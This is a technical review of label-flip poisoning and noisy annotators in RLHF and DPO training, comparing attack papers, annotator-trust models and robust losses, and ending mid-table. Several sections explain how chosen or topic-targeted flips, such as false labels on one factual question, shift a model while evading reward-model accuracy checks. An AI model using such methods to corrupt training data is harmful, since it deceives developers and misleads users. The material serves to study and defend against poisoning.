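In the 2023 paper *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues used PPO and preference labels from PKU-SafeRLHF to train LLaMA-7B to avoid harmful answers. They reversed 5% of the labels, chosen with the narrower goal of making the model write longer answers without obviously damaging its safety.

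| | No labels reversed | 5% chosen for length and stealth | 5% drawn from pairs where the shorter answer had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 86 | 74 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 73% | 57% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Reward-model accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

The reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only that would hardly have noticed the effect. In a variant meant to affect only questions beginning with "How", the language model wrote longer answers to 70% of those questions and 54% of the others, so the effect partly spread beyond its target.

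The reversed labels in the last column, called "Random Flip" in the paper, came only from pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer, so every one of them favoured the longer answer. The comparison therefore measures the value of choosing carefully among useful pairs, and probably understates the gap between chosen errors and uniformly random ones.

Wang and colleagues had to reverse at least 3% of labels to make answers longer, and reversing 1% did not lengthen them. A dataset can therefore tolerate some deliberately chosen flips, at least when the goal is to change behaviour on every prompt.

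### How few flips can be enough?

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a minimum number of label flips for DPO with a simplified policy that scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. In that setting, reversing a label changes the training gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training and is at most 2β. To make training settle on a chosen target policy, the reversed labels must together cancel the clean data's gradient at that policy. If that gradient has size G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

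G is a sum over the whole dataset, so doubling the dataset with the same mix of pairs doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. An attacker who can flip only a fixed number of labels can therefore do less damage as the dataset grows, but one who can flip a fixed share of them remains as effective.

The effect of the flips also depends on their directions. If they all push the same way, 100 flips have 100 times the effect of one. If they push in unrelated directions, 100 flips have at most 10 times the effect of one, and it would take 10,000 to reach 100 times. Varied data can therefore rule out small attacks, and the paper gives conditions for certifying this. One condition uses the similarity between the two most alike pairs in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate can make that certificate much weaker.

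The paper's tests show that an attacker can find an effective set of flips, but they don't measure what share of labels a typical attack needs to flip. In one test, the researchers picked 7 of 50 labels from SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, and set as the target the policy that reversing those labels would produce. Their algorithms then recovered the same seven labels. The resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The main experiments include no random flips for comparison.

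### Chosen and random flips at the same share

In their later paper on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) compared three ways of reversing 30% of 160,000 SHP labels: at random, on the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, and on pairs chosen to push the policy towards a specific target. They measured how much each trained policy differed from one trained on the original labels, using KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where zero means no difference.

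| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the most different pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the starting point | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| DPO without the 30% most different pairs | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Both changes | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for a 30% random flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

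With plain DPO, flips on the most different pairs moved the policy almost four times as far as random flips did, and targeted flips moved it seven times as far. Correcting for random flips with the method that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed (last row) cut the damage from random flips by three-quarters but nearly quadrupled the damage from targeted ones. The correction assumes that flips have weakened every preference equally, so at a 30% flip rate it makes each label's initial push on the policy 2.5 times as strong. This restores honest preferences after random flips, but it also strengthens the preferences an attacker has inserted.

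The proposed defence removes or downweights the pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels are false. Yang and colleagues prove that it limits how much the policy can change under any set of flips within a budget the developer must specify. Removing these pairs worked very well when they were exactly the ones the attacker had falsified, but it made matters slightly worse against targeted flips, because only 42% of the falsified labels were among them.

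The defence also changes the policy by itself. With no attack, discarding the 30% most different pairs moved the policy by 0.018. In a separate test on 6,000 HH-RLHF pairs, which measured KL over two answers per prompt, targeted flips of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels moved plain DPO by 0.015, 0.034, 0.083 and 0.120. At 30%, the policy moved by 0.150 with removal alone, 0.072 with the penalty alone and 0.071 with both. At 5%, using both moved it by 0.039, so the defence changed the policy more than the attack did.

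These distances measure change, not loss of quality, and the clean policy had also learned from imperfect labels. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They trained only a small scoring layer on fixed text features, so the figures are weak evidence about the answers a full language model would write.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Bradley-Terry scores are also used to rank whole models, and a handful of labels can change those rankings. Chatbot Arena, for example, converts its users' votes into a score for each model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two moved one version of GPT-4 above another.

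Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed model to much weaker ones, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such results are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each one sharply lowers the second-placed model's score. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. By comparison, in an earlier study that Huang and colleagues describe, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places.

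The share of votes needed varied widely. It took 28 of 29,845 votes (0.09%) on the site's image version and 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) on its web search version. On MT-Bench, which uses carefully designed questions and more expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355 (2.7%).

The result raises more concern about rankings than about reward models. Huang and colleagues removed votes instead of falsifying them, and the two leading models were so nearly tied that a tiny change in score could swap them. If a reward model swaps two nearly equal answers, the policy gets almost no worse. This sensitivity would matter in training only if the policy could exploit the small change, for example by making every answer longer.

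### What the attacker would need

The strongest attacks require knowledge that a contractor who sees one pair at a time doesn't have. Wang and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a reward model trained on clean labels, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would struggle to get one. The targeted attacks on DPO require the features of every pair, the original labels and details of the training method.

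Getting access to the right pairs is a greater obstacle for attackers. In the 2023 experiment, the 5% of labels were selected from the whole dataset. Annotators who label a random 5% of pairs would see only about 5% of those most useful to an attacker, so they would need to control far more than 5% of the labelling to carry out the same attack. Annotators who persistently reverse their choices also leave a pattern that developers can look for. Collecting several independent labels for each pair makes the attack harder still.

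Someone who can edit a finished dataset, such as an employee of a labelling company or the maintainer of a public dataset that developers download, faces none of these limits. An attacker can also use public voting sites, where voters write their own prompts and can concentrate on one topic. In the presidential example, 0.39% of the dataset was enough because all the false labels fell on a single question. This change would also be harder to notice than answers that are a third longer on average, since a developer would have to ask about South Africa's president to find it.

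## What happens when the conflict comes from particular annotators?

An annotator who always picks the worse answer is still useful if we know to invert their labels, as with a dataset in which most labels are flipped. This requires a record of which annotator gave each label. An annotator who guesses at random provides no information, whether or not their labels are inverted.

Suppose five annotators give 100 labels each. Reliable annotators make no errors, random ones get half their labels wrong, and reversed ones get all of them wrong. The table uses the sample-cost factor to show how many clean labels the 500 labels are equivalent to, first with all of them pooled, then with the random annotators' labels dropped and the reversed annotators' labels flipped.

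| Annotators | Flip rate when pooled | Value when pooled | Value when each annotator's type is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reliable | 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 4 reliable, 1 random | 10% | 320 | 400 |
| 4 reliable, 1 reversed | 20% | 180 | 500 |
| 2 reliable, 3 random | 30% | 80 | 200 |
| 2 reliable, 2 random, 1 reversed | 40% | 20 | 300 |

A reversed annotator does more harm than a random one in a pooled dataset, but is more useful once developers know which annotators are which. Most of the gain comes from no longer treating the reversed labels as correct. With four reliable annotators and one reversed, discarding the reversed annotator's labels raises the value from 180 to 400, and inverting them instead raises it to 500.

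### Learning whom to trust

Developers rarely know these types in advance, so they have to infer them from the labels. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate workers' competence together with the rewards of the items they compare. TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), a method for control tasks from Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, does the same with a neural reward model that also trains a policy. It adds one number per annotator to the Bradley-Terry model:

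P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k · (r(A) − r(B)))

The trust value α_k can be negative. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, an annotator with a trust of 1 picks A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 picks it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 picks it 12% of the time.

Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together. Write Δ for the learned reward gap, and let y be 1 if the annotator preferred A and 0 otherwise. Each label then moves the annotator's trust in proportion to:

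(y − σ(α_k · Δ)) · Δ

Suppose the gap is 2 and every trust value is 0, so the formula predicts an even split. A reliable annotator who picks A 88% of the time raises their trust by an average of (0.88 − 0.50) × 2 = 0.76 per label. A reversed annotator who picks A 12% of the time lowers theirs by the same amount. A random annotator's labels cancel out on average. If chance has raised the random annotator's trust to 0.5, the formula predicts A 73% of the time, and each new label moves their trust back towards zero by an average of (0.50 − 0.73) × 2 = −0.46.

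This calculation holds the reward fixed and describes only the average push. In real training, the reward changes at every step and each batch of labels is small. Hosseini and colleagues therefore rescale the trust values so that the largest is always 1 or −1, and give extra weight to annotators whose trust is far from zero. In a test with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed, a simulated walker reached a return of about 950 with the extra weight and about 550 without it.

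### Why the majority decides

The labels are not enough to identify which annotators are reversed. The formula contains only the product of trust and reward gap, so changing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves its predictions the same. With three reliable annotators and one reversed one, the correct reward with trust values of 1, 1, 1 and −1 fits the labels just as well as the opposite reward with values of −1, −1, −1 and 1. Collecting more labels doesn't help, and a policy trained on the opposite reward would learn to produce the worst behaviour.

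TTP starts by giving every annotator equal trust and every behaviour a reward of zero, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in which the reward follows the larger side. Annotators who agree with the resulting reward then gain trust, which strengthens that reward further.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known true reward, using 200 random seeds per setting. They counted a run as correct if the learned and true rewards had a correlation above 0.5.

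| Annotators | Correct when the reward starts at zero | Correct when the reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The method fails with a large random starting reward because the annotators who happen to agree with that reward gain trust, whether or not they are the majority. Smaller starting rewards, including ones about the size an ordinary neural network would produce, still gave the correct result at least 92% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

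The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, reversed and random annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method recovered the correct reward in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, in about half when the two were tied, and in hardly any when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Random annotators made little difference, although a large number of them made the result less clear-cut near a tie.

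This boundary is equivalent to the 50% threshold for random flips. The pooled flip rate is the share of reversed annotators plus half the share of random ones, so it is below 50% exactly when reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. Pooled labels would therefore also favour the better answer in every mixture where TTP succeeds. Learning which annotators to trust makes much better use of the labels in those mixtures, but it doesn't extend the range of mixtures in which training favours the better answer.

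A single trust value also works only if an annotator is equally reliable on every pair. When the simulated saboteur reversed a random half of its labels, its trust value correctly settled near zero. But an annotator who gave dishonest labels only on questions about South Africa's president would get a high trust value, and the false labels would carry full weight.

### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues built TTP on PEBBLE and compared it with plain PEBBLE, RIME, which filters suspect labels, and MCP, which creates extra training examples to dilute corrupted ones. Four scripted teachers labelled separate sets of clips, so no two judged the same pair. Three were reliable, and the fourth gave reversed labels.

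On Sweep Into, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TTP, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah Run, where a simulated animal learns to run, TTP's return was about 800, while RIME, the next best method, reached at most 570. When the fourth teacher answered at random instead, all the methods learned and TTP's lead shrank.

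These comparisons mostly measure the value of knowing who gave each label, because TTP uses that information and the other three methods do not. The researchers also acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for an annotator who is always wrong. A fairer comparison is with a method that used the same reward network and also tracked annotators, but estimated each one's chance of giving the correct label instead of a signed trust value. On the walker, with the mixture of two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed, this method levelled off at about 850, compared with TTP's 950, then dropped to about 700 late in training.

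The walker experiments also varied the number of labels from 500 to 5,000 across several mixtures of five teachers. With four or five reliable teachers, returns were already fairly high at 500 labels and improved little after 2,000 to 3,000. With two reliable and three random teachers, the agent needed 3,000 to 5,000 labels to do well. When reversed teachers dominated, extra labels did not bring the same improvement.

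The grid also supports the claim that reversed labels are useful. With 500 labels, two reliable teachers and three random ones produced a return of 263. Replacing one random teacher with a reversed one raised the return to 533. Under pooling, this change should have lowered the return, because it cuts the labels' value from 80 to 20. If the reversed teacher's labels are inverted, the change instead raises the value from 200 to 300. The evidence is modest because each setting had five runs and the reversed teacher didn't help in one of the four such comparisons.

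The theory behind TTP doesn't cover these experiments. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if annotators are linked by pairs they have both judged, the labels determine the reward and the trust values, apart from the overall sign and a constant added to the reward. If one annotator judged only cooking answers and another only medical ones, each could be right or reversed independently of the other. The teachers in the control tasks shared no pairs. Only the common reward network connected their labels, and how well that works depends on how the network generalises.

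### When the minority is honest

TTP's formula treats an annotator with opposite tastes the same way as a saboteur. If three annotators like detailed answers and the fourth likes brief ones, the fourth gets negative trust, and training then counts that person's honest choices as evidence for detail.

Ordinary training can override a minority's labels, though it does not invert them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

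Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and everyone always picks the answer that suits them better. Then 80% of labels favour the answer without the grant, and its learned reward is 1.39 points higher. A population of identical users who each chose that answer 80% of the time would produce the same gap. The gap reflects the relative sizes of the two groups, not how strongly each group prefers its answer.

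Now suppose that reading about the grant lowers a high-income student's reward by 1 point and raises a low-income student's by 20. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If the low-income student gains only 2 points, the average becomes −0.4 and the chatbot should not mention it. The labels are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when each person supplies a single comparison, every method falls well short of the best possible average reward on some populations, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as people's choices become more decisive.

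The share of conflicting labels in this example therefore depends on the developers' goal. If the true reward is whatever most users prefer, the 20% of labels from low-income students conflict with it. If the true reward is the average benefit and the grant is worth 20 points, the other 80% conflict. If each student has a separate reward, no labels conflict. Developers who call the minority's labels noise are deciding whom the system should serve, and they can't justify that decision from the labels alone.

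### Why the favourite can lose

When there are three or more answers, a learned reward that follows the Borda count (an answer's average chance of beating another) can also go against the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red has the highest Borda count, even though three of the five people prefer blue.

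| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three out of five people rank blue first, so it beats each of the other colours, but red gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to green. If green were not an option, blue would win by three votes to two. The order of blue and red therefore depends on a third colour that nobody ranked first.

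The blue supporters can change the result by lying. If two of them mark green above red, red's total falls to 5 and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives annotators this incentive to misreport their preferences. Honest disagreement can thus lead annotators to submit labels that even they consider false. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the failures to expect from RLHF, along with the loss of rare but important preferences.

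### Two instructions in one dataset

Hidden context can also come from the developers' instructions. In HH-RLHF, some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both is trained without information about which question the annotator was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

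| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks, although the annotators may all have followed their instructions correctly. The researchers' alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each answer, which is wide when the labels conflict. In the better of two versions, scoring answers by the bottom of the range cut the share of harmful choices to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. This method needs no record of who gave a label or why, but someone must still decide that answers people disagree about should score badly.

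### Reliability scores for language models

Methods for language models usually assume a single underlying preference and score annotators by how well they match it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which needs several people to judge each pair. RGPO uses estimates of the annotators' reliability to infer the likely verdict on each pair, uses those verdicts to update the reliability estimates, and repeats until both settle. It then drops pairs whose likely verdict is a tie and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs where reliable annotators agree.

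RGPO raised 32 of the 36 reported win rates when combined with DPO and two related methods, in tests on two datasets and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding it to DPO on the MultiPref dataset raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%, and its length-adjusted win rate on general prompts from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had done very badly on one of the datasets.

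Much of RGPO's improvement may come from removing contested pairs. In MultiPref, 12% of pairs are ties by a plain vote count, but RGPO classified 29% as ties and left them out. The weights on the remaining pairs differ only mildly. If all annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair counts only about 1.7 times as much as one decided by three votes to two. Using the weights without the reliability estimates gave results close to plain DPO. The second dataset doesn't record who gave each label, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as a separate annotator. RGPO still helped there, so its gains do not prove that it identified unreliable people.

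*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their choices with the preferences of the model in training, so it doesn't need several labels per pair. Suppose the model gives Ramaphosa an 88% chance of being the better answer. A label for Zuma then has a 55% chance of being correct if the annotator is right 90% of the time, but only 17% if the annotator is right 60% of the time. On MultiPref, with a separate score for each of 227 annotators, the method raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate by 3.0 points for Mistral-7B and 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. On another dataset, where it treated all labels as coming from one annotator, the gains were 7.0 and 3.3 points, so the benefit doesn't clearly depend on knowing who gave each label. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable.

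Neither method can tell an annotator with unusual values from a careless one. Huang and colleagues say that the underlying preference is a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but someone who consistently disagrees with it still gets a low score. The win rates cannot show whether this matters, because they measure one judge's opinion of the answers, not how well the answers suit each group.

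### When more annotators stop helping

Hiring more annotators averages out their random errors but not the errors they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out when adding annotators stops helping. In each of K rounds, an agent tries a policy, and M annotators compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each annotator's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour may differ from an ideal annotator's, as long as the differences add up to no more than ω over all the rounds.

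Regret is the total amount, over all rounds, by which the agent's chance of pleasing the ideal annotator falls short of the best policy's. If the agent already knows how its environment works, the paper's algorithm keeps regret to roughly:

√(K/M) + ω

The expression leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below roughly the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 rounds and four annotators, the first term is 50. Hiring 16 annotators would cut it to 25 but would not reduce the second. With four annotators, the two terms are equal when ω is 50, meaning each annotator differs from the ideal by an average of half a percentage point per round. When ω is larger, shared bias can add more regret than random error, and extra annotators help little in the worst case.

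Ignoring the bias can make regret much higher. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which pooling all the labels and treating them as unbiased gives regret of about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With the same numbers, this is 5,000 instead of about 100. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to rounds where its estimates are uncertain. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if the real value is higher. If the agent also has to learn how its environment works, regret has another term, which grows with √K and does not shrink with more annotators because they all judge the same behaviour.

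The algorithm does not learn which annotators to trust. All annotators share the same limit ω, so one who reverses every label can make the guarantee useless even if the rest are perfect. TTP, by contrast, would invert that person's labels. Honest disagreement has the same effect if it persists. An annotator whose choices differ from the ideal by five percentage points in every round uses up 500 of the budget in 10,000 rounds and 5,000 in 100,000, so the guaranteed average regret per round never falls to zero. Shi and colleagues leave populations with more than one true reward to future work.

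## Which remedies slow the degradation, and where do they stop working?

When researchers flip 40% of the labels at random, plain DPO's win rate falls, and the best training losses prevent a little under half of that fall. Filters that drop suspicious labels also help, especially in simulated control, but a filter that starts with a poor reward model can do more harm than good. Developers can also pay for several labels per pair. All these remedies rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

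### Changing the loss

Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong and trains partly on the opposite choice:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · L(recorded label) + ε · L(reversed label)

Here L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and ε is the developer's estimate of the flip rate. When applied to DPO, the method is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Smoothing does not undo the flips. In the presidential example with a 25% flip rate, smoothing with ε = 0.25 has the same average effect as applying the random flips a second time. The target preference for Ramaphosa falls from 69% to 60%, and the learned gap falls from 0.80 to 0.39. Smoothing does discourage memorising, because the loss never rewards certainty about a single label.

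Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, removes the average effect of the flips. Write C for the loss on the original label and R for the loss on its reverse. After random flips, the losses average:

L(recorded) = (1 − ε)C + εR

L(reversed) = εC + (1 − ε)R

Multiplying the first line by 1 − ε, the second by ε, and subtracting makes R cancel and leaves (1 − 2ε)C. The developer can therefore recover the original loss, on average, with:

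corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the prediction instead. Their method, called UDPO when combined with DPO, passes the model's predicted preference through the flip formula before comparing it with the label:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]

Δ is the learned gap in favour of the recorded choice. A model that gives Ramaphosa an 88% chance now predicts that only 69% of labels will favour him, so it can keep the true gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers works the same way.

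Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), doesn't need a flip rate. It gives less weight to labels that the model finds unlikely:

loss = −β′ · log(average of q^(1/β′))

Here q is the probability the model gives to a recorded label. A very large β′ gives plain DPO. With β′ = 2 and unlimited labels, the formula doubles every gap that plain DPO would learn. With β′ = 1, the gap grows without limit in favour of the answer with the majority of labels.

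The table applies these formulas to a 25% flip rate, with unlimited labels on a single pair and the correct ε.

| Loss | Learned gap when the true gap is 2 | Learned gap when the true gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Robust DPO | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| UDPO | 2.00 | 4.00 |

### Why the correction gets noisy near 50%

Robust DPO makes every label push the scores harder, by an extra ε/(1 − 2ε). The wrong labels push harder too. With unlimited data the extra pushes balance at the right gap, but in a small sample they may not. Flipping one label changes its corrected loss by the size of the gap divided by 1 − 2ε, so the variance that flips add is:

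variance = ε(1 − ε)Δ² / (1 − 2ε)²

| Flip rate | Extra push from every label | Variance when the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 24 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 99 |
| 49% | 24.5 | 2,499 |

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a developer can skip dividing by 1 − 2ε, because multiplying the loss by a constant does not move its minimum. The variance then stays small, but the useful signal shrinks towards zero, so training still needs just as many labels.

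The extra push also never fades, so the corrected loss keeps driving the two scores apart even when the model is almost certain of a recorded label. A network that can memorise its data could keep lowering this loss indefinitely by separating every pair in the recorded direction, including the mislabelled pairs. UDPO avoids this problem because its push fades when the model's prediction strongly matches or contradicts a label.

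Robust DPO fully recovered the lost performance in an easy test. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with positive reviews scoring close to 1. They trained on 10,000 pairs that differed clearly in reward, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as plain DPO on unflipped labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the flips cut the score from 0.99 to 0.78. Smoothing raised the score to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94, recovering about three-quarters of the drop. By the sample-size factor, those 10,000 labels are equivalent to only 400 clean ones, evidently enough to learn that a review should be positive.

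### The losses compared on the same data

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested most of these losses on a harder problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5 compared each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the model before preference training. The table shows win rates averaged over both models and both datasets.

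| Loss | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Points lost from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% | 17.1 |
| cDPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% | 14.0 |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% | 11.6 |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 9.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% | 8.7 |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 9.5 |

Robust DPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO lost about nine points, while plain DPO lost 17, so they prevented 44% to 49% of the loss. cDPO lost less than plain DPO only because it started lower, and both ended at the same level.

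Comparing UDPO at 40% flips with plain DPO at 0% flatters UDPO. The two scores are nearly equal, which suggests a full recovery, but UDPO was already almost ten points ahead without any added flips. Resistance to wrong labels may explain only part of that lead. The datasets do contain errors of their own, which plain DPO has time to memorise in three passes through the data, but the KL penalty may also matter. UDPO's lead at 0% was 11 to 14 points on summaries, where β was 0.5, but only 5 to 8 points on dialogue, where β was 0.1. A loss that widens the learned gaps partly cancels a strong penalty, so a developer might get some of the same gain by lowering β. The researchers kept β fixed within each dataset but tried three settings of the extra parameter in cDPO, robust DPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO at every flip rate.

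Correcting a separate reward model helped by a similar amount. In this test, each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and the judge compared its choice with the starting model's default answer. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the average win rate by 14.5 points for the ordinary reward model, 13.4 for the smoothed one, 10.5 with robust DPO's correction, and 8.4 with UDPO's. On dialogue with Qwen, the ordinary reward model's choices won only 43.9% of the time at that flip rate, so they were worse than the default answers. UDPO's correction raised the win rate to 58.2%.

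The corrected reward model also led to better results after reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues used both reward models to train Qwen with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. With 40% of labels flipped, the policy's win rate was 48.5% with the ordinary reward model and 56.5% with the corrected one. Without added flips, the win rates were 55.0% and 60.3%.

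Three people also judged responses to 100 prompts from the Qwen dialogue test with 40% of labels flipped. They gave UDPO a win rate of 67.6% and plain DPO 62.6%. This five-point lead was smaller than the nine-point lead UDPO had when GPT-5 judged the same comparison.

Results vary more on UltraFeedback without added flips. UDPO beat plain DPO by 9 points with Llama-3.1-8B, 4 with Qwen-3-8B and 7 with Qwen-3-14B. Dr. DPO, which had matched robust DPO on the smaller models, beat plain DPO by less than half a point on both 8B models.

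### Guessing the flip rate

Robust DPO and UDPO both invert the flip formula, so they require the flip rate ε. Suppose the real flip rate in the presidential example is 10% and the true gap is 2. A developer who assumes 5% learns a gap of 1.65, and one who assumes 15% learns 2.67. If the developer assumes 20%, no finite gap fits, because the labels favour Ramaphosa more often than a 20% flip rate would allow, and training pushes the gap up without limit.

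Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm UDPO, but their proof assumes that without flips everyone would choose the same answer. An unlimited reward gap between the two answers is correct only under that assumption, not when the original labels are split. Their recommended default corresponds to a flip rate of 44%, so in the ideal case any pair on which more than 56% of labels favour one answer gets an unlimited gap, and the reward no longer distinguishes a slight preference from an overwhelming one. Win rates wouldn't show this because they ignore the size of each win. If the labels are split because people honestly disagree, the method completely overrides the minority.

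Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing several values on held-out labels. Random flips in those labels lower every model's measured accuracy by the same formula, so with enough data, the model that ranks answers most accurately should still score highest. A developer could also include some pairs where one answer is obviously better and measure how often labelers choose the worse one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, few of those errors would come from uncertainty about which answer is better, so the error rate estimates ε directly.

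A single ε describes only random flips. In one test, Wang, Liu and colleagues instead made flips more likely on pairs that a reward model scored as similar. This lowered UDPO's win rate on dialogue with Qwen from 81.2% to 77.9% at an average flip rate of 20%, and from 73.0% to 68.0% at 40%. Plain DPO's win rate changed by less than two points. Flips with a consistent direction are worse. Robust DPO and Dr. DPO both amplify whatever preference the labels show, including a false one. Robust DPO's correction magnified the effect of targeted flips in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below 50% when Cho and colleagues flipped labels to favour short responses.

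### Dropping labels the model doubts

A filter doesn't need a flip rate if the reward model can spot wrong labels itself. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that still surprises a partly trained model is more likely to be wrong. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, measures that surprise as:

surprise = −ln(probability the reward model gives to the recorded choice)

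RIME filters preference labels by the KL divergence between each label and the model's prediction. For a definite label, this is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives that label. RIME keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold, reverses those above an upper threshold, and sets the rest aside until the next update. The upper threshold is 6.9, so RIME reverses a label only when the model gives it less than one chance in a thousand.

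The lower threshold moves during training. Let ρ be the largest loss on any label that RIME trusted at the last update. If correct labels never have a loss above ρ, the model gives the right choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ), and a wrong label must have a surprise of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). For small ρ, this is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2. RIME uses:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + m · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the surprise values, and m falls from 3 to 1 as training proceeds. The last term allows for surprising labels early on, when the agent's behaviour is still changing quickly. If ρ is 0.5 and we ignore the last term, RIME treats a label as suspect when the model gives it less than about a 39% chance.

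The next table averages each method's scores over error rates from 10% to 30%. Loss is the difference between a method's average score and its score with correct labels, which Cheng and colleagues report for four of the six tasks.

| Task | PEBBLE, with errors | RIME, with errors | PEBBLE's loss | RIME's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
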